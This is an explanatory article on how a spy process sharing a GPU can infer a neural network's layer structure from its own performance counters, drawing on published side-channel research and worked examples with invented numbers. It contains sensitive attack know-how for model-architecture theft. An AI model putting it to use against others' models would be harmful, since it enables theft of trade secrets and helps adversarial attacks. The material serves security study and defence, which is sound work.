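# Recovering neural network layer structure from GPU performance counters

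## Shared GPUs, performance counters and the structure of a neural network

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. People use GPUs to train and run neural networks. Several programs can share one GPU, and sharing opens a side channel, a measurable side effect of a computation that reveals something about it. GPUs have performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as cache misses or memory reads. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program could estimate how many input neurons another program's neural network had by reading these counters while both programs ran.

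In these attacks, the victim is the process that trains or runs the network, and the spy is the attacker's process, which runs its own work on the same GPU. The attacker uses the spy to recover the network's layer structure, which consists of the order and types of the layers and the settings the designer chose for each.

### How a GPU runs a network

An NVIDIA GPU contains multiple streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own schedulers, arithmetic units and first-level (L1) caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each SM has separate L1 caches for instructions, ordinary data, constants and textures, the image data that graphics programs look up. All the SMs share one larger second-level (L2) cache, which sits between them and the GPU's much larger and slower main memory.

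Naghibijouybari and colleagues take the Tesla K40 as their typical example. It has 15 SMs, 1.5 MB of L2 cache and 12 GB of memory. Newer chips have far more cache. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of GPU security, lists 50 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of memory for the H100 of 2022. But in both chips the L2 cache is less than a thousandth the size of the memory, so a program that works through a lot of data soon displaces the cache's earlier contents.

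The CPU sends work to the GPU as kernels. A kernel is a program that many threads execute in parallel, each on its own piece of the data. The GPU distributes the threads across the SMs in blocks, and each SM runs them in groups called warps, typically of 32 threads. While one warp waits for data from memory, the SM issues instructions from another to keep the arithmetic units busy. Warps on the same SM compete for those units.

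A GPU runs a neural network as a sequence of kernels. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so the layers run in order. A layer usually takes one or a few kernels, such as a large matrix multiplication followed by a short kernel that applies a simple function to every result. Training adds a second pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to compute how to adjust the weights, and repeats both passes for each batch of examples.

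Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The network's hyperparameters determine the number and size of these multiplications, so anyone who can measure both can infer the hyperparameters. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack that does this through a CPU's cache.

### Layer structure and weights

A hyperparameter is a setting that the designer chooses, such as the number of neurons in a layer, while a weight is a number found by training. For example, a small network that recognises handwritten digits has four layers and takes a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels as input.

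| Layer | Type | Hyperparameters | Output values | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | 8 filters of 5 × 5, stride 1 | 24 × 24 × 8 | 208 | 115,200 |
| 2 | Max pooling | 2 × 2 window, stride 2 | 12 × 12 × 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fully connected | 100 neurons | 100 | 115,300 | 115,200 |
| 4 | Fully connected | 10 neurons | 10 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. For an image of width W, a filter of width F and a stride S, the output has width

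⌊(W − F) / S⌋ + 1,

which gives 24 for the first layer. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. In a fully connected layer every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the ten neurons of the last layer stand for the ten digits. The weight counts include one added constant for each filter or neuron.

The first three columns of the table give the layer structure, which takes little space to write down. The table also gives the number of weights, 116,518, but not their values.

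Hyperparameters and weights also differ in how they affect the GPU's work. If the stride of the first layer changes from 1 to 2, its output shrinks to 12 × 12 × 8 and its multiplications fall to 28,800, a quarter of the original number. The third layer then receives 288 values instead of 1,152, so its number of weights falls from 115,300 to 28,900. Changing this one hyperparameter therefore changes the running time and memory traffic of both layers. If retraining changes every weight instead, the GPU still runs the same kernels in the same order, with the same number of multiplications on matrices of the same size.

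A network's structure therefore affects hardware activity far more than its weights do. *DeepSteal* (2021), a paper on stealing weights through hardware attacks, similarly reports that no effective side channel had yet extracted detailed weights, because a network's control flow and data flow depend too little on them.

A network's structure is worth protecting even without its weights. Yan and colleagues point out that the structure broadly determines a network's accuracy and speed. Finding a good one can take a company many expensive training runs, and a competitor who learns it can skip that search. Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the internal structure of a network a potential "critical trade secret".

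Knowing a network's structure also helps with other attacks, such as those using adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. In a targeted attack, the network must give the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. In the experiments of *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019), targeted attacks succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time when the attacker did not know the architecture and 75.9% of the time with the extracted one. That work recovered the architecture from memory addresses and from traffic between CPU and GPU, which provide much richer information than a spy's counters. Its figures are evidence of how much knowing the structure helps an attacker, but they don't measure how well counters reveal it.

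### Two ways of sharing a GPU

Two processes can share a GPU by taking turns or by running at the same time. Training slides from OLCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, show turn-taking as a row of boxes labelled A, B, C, A, B along a time axis, and simultaneous running as three parallel bars.

By default, processes sharing a GPU take turns, which is called time slicing. Every CUDA program (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs) creates a context, which holds the resources it needs on the GPU. According to *Architecture*, a chapter of NVIDIA's documentation, work from different contexts cannot execute concurrently under the time-sliced scheduler, and each process has the whole GPU to itself during its slice. Since the Pascal generation of 2016, the hardware has been able to interrupt a process in the middle of a kernel, at the level of single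 instructions, so a long training job cannot keep a second process waiting until its kernel ends. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, this gives every process a fair slice.

Time slicing wastes capacity because a process that fills only half of the GPU leaves the other half idle during its turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) addresses this by letting kernels from different processes run at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, these kernels may even run on the same SM, depending on how the load is distributed. Kernels on the same SM share its L1 caches and arithmetic units, along with the L2 cache and memory common to all SMs. Under time slicing, two processes never compete for hardware at the same time, but each resumes on hardware that the other has just used.

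How realistic an attack is depends partly on the sharing mode. NVIDIA recommends MPS only for cooperating processes that effectively form a single application, such as the parts of a scientific simulation. By default, an MPS server accepts processes from one user at a time and makes other users wait. An administrator can lift this restriction, but doing so sacrifices isolation between users. A spy that relies on MPS therefore works only if the operator runs it under the same user account as the victim or has lifted the restriction. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assumed MPS for their attack on a neural network and remarked that the way clouds share GPUs for computing was still evolving. Google Cloud now offers both modes. A spy that works under time slicing requires much less from the operator, which is one reason to take the threat in the time-sliced experiments more seriously.

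### What performance counters measure

GPU makers put counters in their chips to help programmers find out why their code runs too slowly. A kernel may be slow because it waits for memory, uses the cache badly or overloads one type of arithmetic unit. Programmers can use the counters to distinguish these causes, which they cannot do from running time alone.

Programs read GPU performance counters through the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI), a library that NVIDIA ships with CUDA. NVIDIA's command-line profiler at the time, nvprof, was built on the same library, as a reply in the developer-forum thread *Strange difference between CUPTI results and nvprof* confirms. NVIDIA's *Profiler User's Guide* distinguishes events from metrics. An event, such as the number of L2 read misses, is a count from a single hardware counter on the device. The software calculates a metric, such as the share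 of L2 reads that hit, from one or more events.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues sort the readings into five groups.

| Group | What the readings cover |
|---|---|
| Memory | Reads and writes to the GPU's main memory, loads and stores, traffic to the L2 cache |
| Cache | L2 hit rate and throughput |
| Instruction | Instructions executed, by type, and the reasons why warps had to wait |
| Multiprocessor | How busy each type of arithmetic unit in the SMs is |
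| Texture | Hit rate, throughput and use of the cache that serves texture data |

The digit network shows why it helps to have more than one group of counters. Its first and third layers both perform 115,200 multiplications per image, so they are hard to tell apart by floating-point instructions alone. But the first layer, a convolution, reuses its 208 weights at every position of the filter, while the third, which is fully connected, uses each of its weights once. At four bytes per weight, the first layer has to fetch less than 1 KB of weights per image and the third about 461 KB, a difference that is easy to see in the memory counters.

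Performance counters have limits that matter to a programmer, and even more to a spy. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's CUPTI manual, a device can count only a limited number of event groups at once. A programmer who needs more readings can run the same kernel again to collect the rest. A spy can also repeat its own kernel, but by then the victim will have moved on to other work. Some units also have no counter. For a chip with eight multiprocessors and counters on only four, the method given in the manual is to add the four readings and double the sum.

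The same manual describes two ways of collecting events, either for the duration of one kernel or continuously while the GPU works. It also labels each metric "Single-context" if the reading is accurate only while one context is executing on the GPU, or "Multi-context" if it stays accurate when several are. NVIDIA thus told users that another program's presence could disturb some measurements, and presented this as advice for profiling their own code accurately.

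NVIDIA has since deprecated nvprof in favour of newer tools. In CUDA 13.0, it also removed CUPTI's event and metric functions and directed programmers to a replacement. When the first attacks appeared, any user could read the counters. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a driver patch now lets administrators block ordinary users from doing so.

### What the spy can and cannot do

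The spy in the 2018 attack is a program that needs only an ordinary user's rights, with no administrator password or modified driver. It runs on the same GPU as the victim, launches its own kernels, and reads counters through the same profiling tools that any CUDA programmer uses. Unlike attacks that reconstruct a model by querying it, this one does not need to send inputs to the victim's network or read its outputs.

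The attacker must first get onto the victim's machine, which is the hardest step. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assume the attacker has done this and treat placing its virtual machine beside the victim's as a separate problem, which earlier cloud research had studied. Their results therefore show how much an attacker can learn once on the machine, but not how easily it can get there. The raw counter values do not directly reveal a network's structure, so the attacker must also train a classifier beforehand on readings from networks whose structure is known.

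The spy cannot read the victim's memory. If it could, it would copy the weights and not need the counters. Under time slicing, the two processes have separate address spaces. Wang and Oswald write that MPS lacks address-space isolation, but according to NVIDIA's documentation this is true only of chips older than the Volta generation of 2017, and each process has a fully isolated address space from Volta on. On the older chips, a faulty kernel could reach another process's data. The counter attacks do not use that weakness, so fixing it did not stop them.

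The spy also cannot look up the victim's counters. Naghibijouybari and colleagues state that the GPU lets an application observe only the counters related to its own kernels. The CUPTI manual describes some metrics with "Device" scope, which cover every context on the GPU when a program samples them continuously, but the 2018 attack read the counters once for each kernel the spy ran.

The spy can read only the counts of its own cache misses, memory reads and instructions, so the attacker has to learn about the other program from these counts. The attacker wrote the spy's kernels and knows what they do. Run alone, they should produce nearly the same counts every time.

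## How a victim's work changes the spy's own counters

Some of a spy kernel's counts depend only on its code. A kernel that reads 1,000 values executes the same load instructions whatever else the GPU is doing. A victim on the same GPU changes the counts that also depend on the state of the hardware: how many of those loads miss the cache, how much data comes from main memory, and how long the warps wait for it.

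The division is imperfect because some older GPUs have to reissue an instruction after a cache miss, so the number of instructions issued can rise while the number executed stays the same. NVIDIA's CUPTI manual for CUDA 10.2 lists a metric for these repeats.

The attacker collects readings over time as a counter trace and looks for changes in it. How the victim causes those changes depends on how the two processes share the GPU.

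### Contention under MPS

Under MPS, processes running at the same time can slow each other down or push each other's data out of a cache. Naghibijouybari and colleagues designed their 2018 spy to cause this contention across the whole chip. The spy keeps at least one thread block on every SM, because a block competes for L1 caches and arithmetic units only with a victim on the same SM.

Putting a block on every SM also keeps the spy from measuring an idle one. By default, CUPTI measures only one instance of each group of hardware units, according to NVIDIA's *Limitations*, a page on the CUDA 11.0 profiling tools. If that instance has no work, the reading can be zero.

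Within each SM, different threads of the spy use different resources in parallel, so one short kernel can test several resources at once. Some threads read data that falls in different parts of the cache, some access main memory, and others keep the arithmetic units busy.

The spy first loads its data into the cache, so that reading it again would normally produce hits. When the victim runs a layer, its threads fetch weights and inputs, which displace some of the spy's data. The next time the spy reads a displaced item, it misses in the L1 cache and sends a request to the L2 cache. If the victim has displaced the item there too, the request goes on to main memory, and the spy's counters record an extra L2 read, an L2 miss and a memory read for a load that would otherwise have hit in L1.

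The victim's warps compete with the spy's to issue instructions. A spy warp may be ready to multiply two numbers while the arithmetic units are busy, or it may be waiting for data because the victim is using much of the memory bandwidth. The GPU counts these delays as issue stalls and sorts them by cause. NVIDIA's manual has separate metrics for stalls due to memory, stalls due to a busy arithmetic pipeline, and stalls in which the scheduler picked another warp. Each metric is a percentage of all stalls, so an attacker can't expect them all to rise when the victim works harder, because an increase in one lowers others.

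In *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (2019), the journal version of the 2018 paper, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues expected cache and memory readings to be affected most by another program. They also considered issue stalls important, because stalls reflect contention for both the arithmetic units and memory.

This contention can be large. Gilman and Walls (2021) studied performance rather than security in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, but they trained one network while another answered requests on the same RTX 3090 GPU, which resembles a spy and a victim sharing a GPU. Under MPS, requests to ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took about twice as long as when it ran alone.

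Part of that delay comes from waiting for space on the GPU rather than from competition within an SM. Gilman and Walls found that MPS gives a new kernel only the space that earlier kernels leave free. If an earlier kernel has more thread blocks than the GPU can hold at once, the new kernel must wait until all of those blocks have started. Such kernels made up 71% of the kernels used to train VGG-19, another image network, but under 1% of those used to train a speech-recognition network. A spy kernel that arrives behind one of these large kernels spends part of the victim's layer in a queue and measures nothing during that time. The 2018 attack relied on earlier work on the GPU's schedulers to get its blocks onto every SM beside the victim's, but it is less clear how well that would work against a network that fills the whole GPU.

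### The context-switching penalty under time slicing

Under time slicing, the spy and the victim take turns on the GPU, so they can't compete for an arithmetic unit or delay each other's instructions within a turn. Gilman and Walls found that the RTX 3090 switches between processes in a fixed rotation, with turns of about 2 milliseconds. An arithmetic unit is free again as soon as the victim's turn ends.

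Caches are different because their contents outlast the turn. The spy fills part of the L2 cache with its own data, and when the victim runs, its weights and inputs replace some of that data. When the spy resumes, its next kernel has to reload the missing data from memory. These extra misses and the delay they cause are the context-switching penalty. Once the data is reloaded, the spy's later kernels in the same turn should run normally, so most of the information comes from the first kernel after the switch.

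For this reason the spy's kernels need to be short. Suppose a victim's turn displaces three quarters of the spy's data. A spy kernel that reads all its data once has a hit rate of 25%. A kernel that reads the same data 100 times misses only on the first pass, so its hit rate is 99.25%, which is easy to mistake for the rate when no victim is running. A long kernel may also run across several turns, and its single total then combines the effects of several stretches of the victim's work.

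The spy can learn a network's structure from the penalty only if the penalty's size depends on what the victim did during its turn. If every switch emptied the caches, the spy would miss on all its data each time and learn only that another process had run.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues first observed this for neural networks in 2019. They took machine-learning models that launch several kernels in sequence and ran many very short spy kernels in between, each performing some memory and arithmetic operations. The spy's readings changed with the parameters of the victim's model. The researchers attributed this to the overhead of switching, which mainly affected the cache and memory counters. But the paper covers the observation in one paragraph and gives no accuracy figure. The observation is good evidence that the leak exists under time slicing, but it gives little indication of how much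 an attacker could recover through it.

The 2018 paper gives related evidence, with a web browser as the victim instead of a neural network. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that CUDA programs and graphics programs don't run on the GPU at the same time. When a CUDA kernel started, the graphics program froze until the kernel finished. They then ran a CUDA spy made of many short kernels while a browser displayed web pages, so that the spy and the browser alternated. A classifier used the spy's counters to identify which of 200 known websites the browser was showing, with a precision of 93%. This result supports the claim that one program's work can affect the next program's counters even when the two don't run at the same time.

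Other parts of the SM seem to contribute less to the penalty. Gilman and Walls ran two programs that each needed 40 KB of registers per SM on a GPU with 64 KB. The second program crashed with an out-of-memory error, even though the two would have taken turns. They concluded that a process's registers probably stay in place between its turns, since moving them would make switching too slow. If so, neither process has to reload its registers. Cache space isn't reserved this way, so each process can evict the other's cached data.

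### An example with invented numbers

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the victim's work could change the spy's counter readings. A cache stores data in fixed-size blocks called lines, here 128 bytes long. The spy reads 1,024 lines, which take up 128 KB of the L2 cache, and later reads them again. Between the two reads, the victim runs one layer, which evicts some of the spy's lines from the cache.

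| Victim's activity | Share of spy's lines evicted | Misses, in lines | Memory reads, in 32-byte sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Layer A | 25% | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layer B | 75% | 768 | 3,072 |

The last two columns describe the same events in different units. Many of the GPU's memory counters use 32-byte sectors, and each cache line contains four sectors.

The spy's program is identical in all three cases, so the difference between 256 and 768 misses comes entirely from the victim. The attacker learns roughly how much data the victim moved through the cache. The attacker needs earlier measurements from known networks to identify which layer moved it, and even these will not always be enough.

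A simple model shows why. Assume that each new line the victim brings in replaces a randomly chosen line of a cache that holds C lines. One of the spy's lines survives each replacement with probability 1 − 1/C. If the spy has N lines in the cache and the victim brings in v new ones, the expected number of misses is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/C)^v) ≈ N × (1 − e^(−v/C)).

The formula is only an approximation, because real caches use more complicated rules to choose which line to replace. The L2 cache of the Tesla K40 holds 1.5 MB, or 12,288 lines of 128 bytes. By the formula, a victim would evict a quarter of the spy's lines by bringing in about 450 KB of data, and three quarters by bringing in about 2.2 MB.

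We can apply this to two layers of the digit network described earlier, the convolution with 208 weights and the fully connected layer with 115,300. If each layer loads every weight, input and output into the cache exactly once, at four bytes per value, the number of misses depends on how many images the network processes in one batch.

| Images per batch | Spy's misses after the convolution | Spy's misses after the fully connected layer |
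|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 263 |
| 28 | 327 | 325 |
| 64 | 598 | 401 |

With a single image, the fully connected layer's extra weights make it easy to tell apart from the convolution. All the images in a larger batch share those weights, but each image adds its own inputs and outputs, and the convolution has many more of these. The two readings are almost equal at 28 images. At 64 their order is reversed, so a rule the attacker learned from single images would give the wrong answer.

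The convolution and the fully connected layer cause almost the same number of misses, but a second counter, which records stalls from busy arithmetic units, can help distinguish them. With 28 images, the convolution has to compute 129,024 output values and the fully connected layer only 2,800. If one thread computes each value, the convolution can fill every SM at once, while the fully connected layer leaves most of the GPU idle and runs for longer. Under MPS, a spy with a block on every SM would then record many of these stalls during the convolution and fewer during the fully connected layer.

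This comparison isn't available under time slicing, because the arithmetic units are free whenever the spy runs. The attacker has to rely on cache and memory counters, which fits what Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported in 2019.

The model also predicts that in large networks, the spy's miss count barely distinguishes a layer from one twice its size. If a victim brings in five times as much data as the cache can hold, the spy records about 1,017 misses out of 1,024, and doubling the data raises the count only to 1,024. Under MPS the spy can read its data again before the victim has displaced all of it, whereas a time-sliced spy has to wait until the victim's turn is over.

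### Why the attackers counted misses instead of locating them

Attackers who target CPU caches usually look for finer detail than a total. A cache consists of many small sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. In a prime-and-probe attack, the spy fills every set with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times its own reads to find out which sets have lost data. This narrows down which addresses the victim used. If those addresses depend on a secret, such as an encryption key, the attacker can work backwards to the secret.

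Naghibijouybari and colleagues called such attacks "virtually impossible" on GPUs. One of their reasons was that thousands of threads share small caches, so any of them could have caused a miss in a particular set. According to Gilman and Walls, the RTX 3090, for example, has 82 SMs with up to 1,536 threads each, almost 126,000 in total, and a 6 MB L2 cache. That leaves about 50 bytes of cache per thread, less than half a line. Accesses from different threads also arrive in a jumbled order because the SMs switch constantly between warps.

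Another reason involves branches, the points where a program chooses between two pieces of code. On a CPU, an attacker can often find out which piece ran and infer the secret from that. On a GPU, the threads of a warp run together. If some need one piece of code and some need the other, the whole warp goes through both, so the attacker can't tell the choices apart. This is a good argument about encryption keys, but it matters less for the layer structure of a neural network, which hardly depends on such choices.

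The same research group had earlier used contention on GPUs to build covert channels, in which two programs cooperate to pass messages in secret. These programs can create contention in a regular pattern that stands out from the noise. A victim doesn't cooperate, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues judged the same fine-grained timing too noisy to use against it.

They therefore used aggregate counters, which give a total for a whole kernel and don't require the attacker to trace any single miss to its source. On their test GPU, a GeForce GTX 745, each SM has a 12 KB texture cache with four sets. In their website attack, the spy assigned different warps to different sets so that it covered all four in parallel. The classifier used the spy's counter totals for cache and memory activity, whereas a prime-and-probe attacker would have checked which of the four sets had lost data.

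An attacker trying to recover layer structure loses little by not knowing exactly where the weights sit in memory, because their location reveals almost nothing about the number of neurons. A layer's size affects how much data the GPU moves and for how long, and a series of totals captures both.

Still, "virtually impossible" was too strong. Researchers have since worked out how the L2 caches of NVIDIA GPUs assign addresses to sets, and have used this to carry out prime-and-probe attacks on them. The 2018 argument is more convincing as a reason why counters were easier to exploit at the time than as a claim that GPU hardware rules out such attacks.

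### What limits the readings

The spy can combine several counters only if it can read them together. NVIDIA's *Performance Counters*, a page from 2015, describes two hardware mechanisms for collecting counts. The first covers every type of unit on the chip, but for many types it covers only some of the units at a time. The second covers all the SMs at once but nothing outside them. If a request includes more counters than the hardware can handle, the kernel runs repeatedly, and each run is called a pass.

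Even for an ordinary programmer, the passes may not match exactly, because the GPU can distribute the work differently each time. NVIDIA guarantees correct comparisons only between values from the same pass. A spy's victim also moves on between passes, so the spy might count misses during a convolution and stalls during the pooling layer after it. An attacker who wants several counters for the same moment has to choose ones that fit into one pass.

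Newer tools still have this restriction. According to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Profiling API*, the GPU must replay the kernel to collect metrics that need several passes. The replacement interface, described in NVIDIA's *CUPTI Range Profiling API*, still has a setting for the replay method.

Reading the counters also takes time. In the example in NVIDIA's CUPTI manual, the program waits for the GPU to become idle, switches on the counters, launches the kernel, waits for it to finish and then reads the values. While the counters are on, the profiled program's kernels run one at a time. These steps leave gaps between the spy's measurements, and a short layer that starts and ends within a gap shows up, if at all, only through the data it displaced from the cache. The spy therefore has to take readings more often when the victim's layers are shorter.

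Continuous sampling avoids the forced ordering of kernels, but NVIDIA recommends it only for counters that fit in a single pass. NVIDIA also notes that nothing in its sample program links a sample to what the GPU was doing at that moment, though the program can add timestamps, which NVIDIA says give a coarse match. With continuous sampling, values may also arrive late, and NVIDIA warns that the last ones may be lost.

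Other programs on the GPU add noise. In the invented example, layer A evicted 25% of the spy's lines and caused 256 misses. If a third process independently evicts a quarter of all lines in the same interval, only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the spy's lines survive, and it records 448 misses. The attacker can't tell from this count whether two programs each displaced a quarter of the lines or one larger layer displaced 44%. On a desktop computer, the program that draws the screen is enough to cause such interference. Time slicing doesn't prevent all of it. Gilman and Walls found signs that data transfers from different processes can slow each other down even when their kernels take turns.

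The GPU's own scheduling can also affect the counters in ways that look like a victim's work. According to NVIDIA, on Pascal and later chips, a kernel's measured duration includes any time it spends interrupted while another process runs. This can help a spy, because an unusually long kernel suggests that another process ran. On Volta and later chips, however, a program running under MPS may get inflated counts just because another MPS program has ended, which an attacker could mistake for a large layer.

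NVIDIA's documents are slightly inconsistent about whose activity the counters include. The CUPTI manual for CUDA 10.2 states that almost all events and metrics cover only the profiled context, even when several contexts are active on the GPU. The exceptions it marks as device-wide are counters for the links between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Among older chips, according to NVIDIA, only certain models separate L2 and memory metrics by context, including those with compute capability 5.0, NVIDIA's version number for the GTX 745's hardware. This is consistent with the 2018 account of a spy that read only its own counts.

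For CUDA 11.0, though, NVIDIA warns that L2 and memory readings can include traffic from other contexts, which the profiler cannot exclude. The difference may come from the newer chips and profiling interface that this release supports. If the warning applies, a rise in the spy's memory reading could include the victim's own traffic as well as the misses the victim caused. That would give the attacker more direct information than contention does, but a classifier trained on one kind of reading might not work on the other.

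## The 2018 experiment: estimating the number of input neurons

An attacker can use contention to learn a network's structure only if the spy's counters change in a regular way with the victim's work. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this for the number of input neurons. They ran a small training program with different numbers of input neurons, recorded counter traces from a spy running beside it under MPS, and trained classifiers to infer the number from these traces. The best classifier was right for about 86% of them.

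### The victim and the spy

The victim program came from Rodinia, a collection of benchmarks that Che, Boyer and colleagues presented in *Rodinia* (2009) to help hardware architects study GPUs. The program trains a layered neural network by back-propagation, the usual training method. According to its documentation page, *Back Propogation*, it makes the forward and backward passes described earlier and can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel.

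An input neuron holds one value of the input and does no calculation. A network that reads grey images therefore needs one input neuron per pixel. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used between 64 and 65,536 input neurons, enough for grey images from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels.

The 2018 paper doesn't give the sizes of the other layers. The compiler project LLVM uses a modified copy of the program as one of its tests. In this copy, which the contributor proton described in *Backprop kernel from Rodinia Benchmark* (2018), the network has one output neuron and a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 16 neurons. If the 2018 victim had the same layers, nearly all its weights connected the input to the hidden layer. At four bytes each, these weights would take up about 4 KB with 64 input neurons and about 4.2 MB with 65,536. The Tesla K40's L2 cache is 1.5 MB, which is far more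 than the smaller figure but less than half the larger one. The number of input neurons would then determine almost all of the program's work, which would make it easy to detect.

The researchers measured accuracy on a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop graphics card, in a computer running Ubuntu 16.04 and NVIDIA driver 384.11. They also verified the vulnerability on a Tesla K40 and a Titan V, which belong to an older and a newer generation of chips, so the leak is unlikely to be specific to one chip. They published no accuracy figures for these two cards.

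The spy launched several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to cover one complete run of the victim's kernel. Each trace contains one set of readings from each of 100 spy kernels, and the researchers collected 10 traces for every network size. A victim that runs longer would require more spy kernels.

The researchers controlled both programs, which made this experiment easier than an attack would be. They could make sure that the spy was running when the victim started, whereas a real spy would have to detect the start of training from its own readings. The researchers don't explain whether the GPU could collect all their counters in a single pass. If it couldn't, they could run the victim again for the rest, but an attacker has no control over when the victim runs.

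### Reducing a trace to summary statistics

Two traces of the same network never match reading by reading, partly because the victim may start slightly earlier in one than in the other. For an attack on web browsers in the same paper, the researchers first tried dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one series to line it up with another. This took a lot of computation, and they got better accuracy by replacing each series with a few summary statistics. They then used summary statistics for the neural network too.

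Suppose six consecutive spy kernels record 10, 20, 60, 50, 30 and 10 L2 misses. A real trace is longer, but the calculation is the same.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest reading | 10 |
| Maximum | Highest reading | 60 |
| Mean | Average reading | 30 |
| Slope | Average rise per reading, from the best-fitting straight line | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of a reading from the mean | 19.1 |
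| Skew | Whether the extreme readings lie mostly above or below the mean | 0.43 |
| Kurtosis | How much of the spread comes from a few extreme readings | 1.61 |

To calculate skew and kurtosis, one subtracts the mean from each reading and divides by the standard deviation. Skew is the average of the cubed results, and kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

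These statistics contain very little information about order. Reversing the six readings would change only the slope, from 0.57 to −0.57. Naghibijouybari and colleagues kept some of the order by dividing each series into segments. In the browser attack, for example, they calculated the statistics separately for the first and second halves. Losing the order does little harm when the attacker wants a single number, and it makes the method less sensitive to when the victim starts. But an attacker who wants to list a network's layers in sequence needs the order.

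### Choosing features and a classifier

Each statistic of each counter is a feature, an item of data that a classifier can use. In the 2019 journal version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues explain that they ranked the features by information gain and kept the top 20. Information gain is the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the answer:

gain = H(size) − H(size | feature).

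H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely sizes, H(size) is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the size. A feature that reliably separates the four smallest sizes from the four largest leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so its gain is 1 bit. The ranking scores each feature separately, so two features that carry the same information can both rank near the top.

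The researchers compared three standard classifiers.

**Naive Bayes** learns how each feature is distributed for each network size. Given a new trace, it calculates

P(size) × P(feature 1 | size) × P(feature 2 | size) × …

for every size and picks the one with the largest product. The researchers used the Gaussian version, which assumes that each feature follows a bell curve. Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the features are independent once the size is known. Counter features are not, since one displaced cache line can cause both an L2 miss and a memory read, and naive Bayes then counts the same evidence twice.

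A **random forest** consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the mean number of misses is above 25, to reach an answer. Each is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest returns the most common answer. For the browser attack, the researchers used 100 trees.

The 3-nearest-neighbour classifier stores all the training traces. For a new trace, it finds the three stored traces with the most similar features and predicts the most common label among them.

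The six readings above show how the vote works. To keep the calculation short, the example uses only two features of the new trace, its mean (30) and its standard deviation (19.1). The training traces are also invented. The distance is the straight-line distance between two points on a graph of the two features.

| Input neurons in training trace | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from new trace |
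|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 21 | 15 | 9.9 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 6.8 |
| 2,048 | 33 | 21 | 3.6 |
| 2,048 | 35 | 18 | 5.1 |
| 4,096 | 47 | 24 | 17.7 |
| 4,096 | 51 | 26 | 22.1 |

The three nearest traces are at distances of 3.6, 5.1 and 6.8. Two come from networks with 2,048 input neurons and one from a network with 1,024, so the classifier predicts 2,048.

A classifier should be tested on traces it wasn't trained on, so the researchers used 10-fold cross-validation. This method divides the traces into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the remaining one, repeating the process until each part has been the test set once. It makes good use of a small number of traces because every trace is used for both training and testing.

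### How accurate the classifiers were

The researchers report three scores for each classifier. Suppose that 10 traces come from networks with 2,048 input neurons, and that the classifier answers 2,048 for 12 traces, 9 of them correctly. Its precision for this size is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers of 2,048 that are right, and recall is the share of the true 2,048s that it finds. The F-measure combines the two:

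F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is about 82% here. The measured scores are averages, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Classifier | F-measure, % | Precision, % | Recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 80.0 (18.5) | 81.0 (16.1) | 80.0 (21.6) |
| 3-nearest-neighbour | 86.6 (6.6) | 88.6 (13.1) | 86.3 (7.8) |
| Random forest | 85.5 (9.2) | 87.3 (16.3) | 85.0 (5.3) |

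The nearest-neighbour classifier's 86.3% recall is a better measure of how often the attack succeeds than the 88.6% precision that Naghibijouybari and colleagues emphasise. With the same number of traces for every input size, average recall equals the share of all traces that the classifier labels correctly.

These scores should be compared with random guessing, but the researchers give only the range of sizes, from 64 to 65,536. If each size was double the one before, there were 11 sizes and 110 traces, and a random guess would be right about 9% of the time. The published scores don't quite fit this, because a recall of 85.0% would require 93.5 correct answers out of 110, which is impossible if each trace was tested once. All three recalls do fit 80 traces, with 64, 69 and 68 correct answers, which would mean eight sizes and a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly. Either way, the classifiers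 did far better than chance, so the spy's counters contained information about the size of the victim's input layer.

The comparison between classifiers is much weaker evidence. If there were 80 traces, the nearest-neighbour classifier got only one more right than the random forest. The overall success rate is also fairly uncertain with so few traces. For 69 correct answers out of 80, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 92%.

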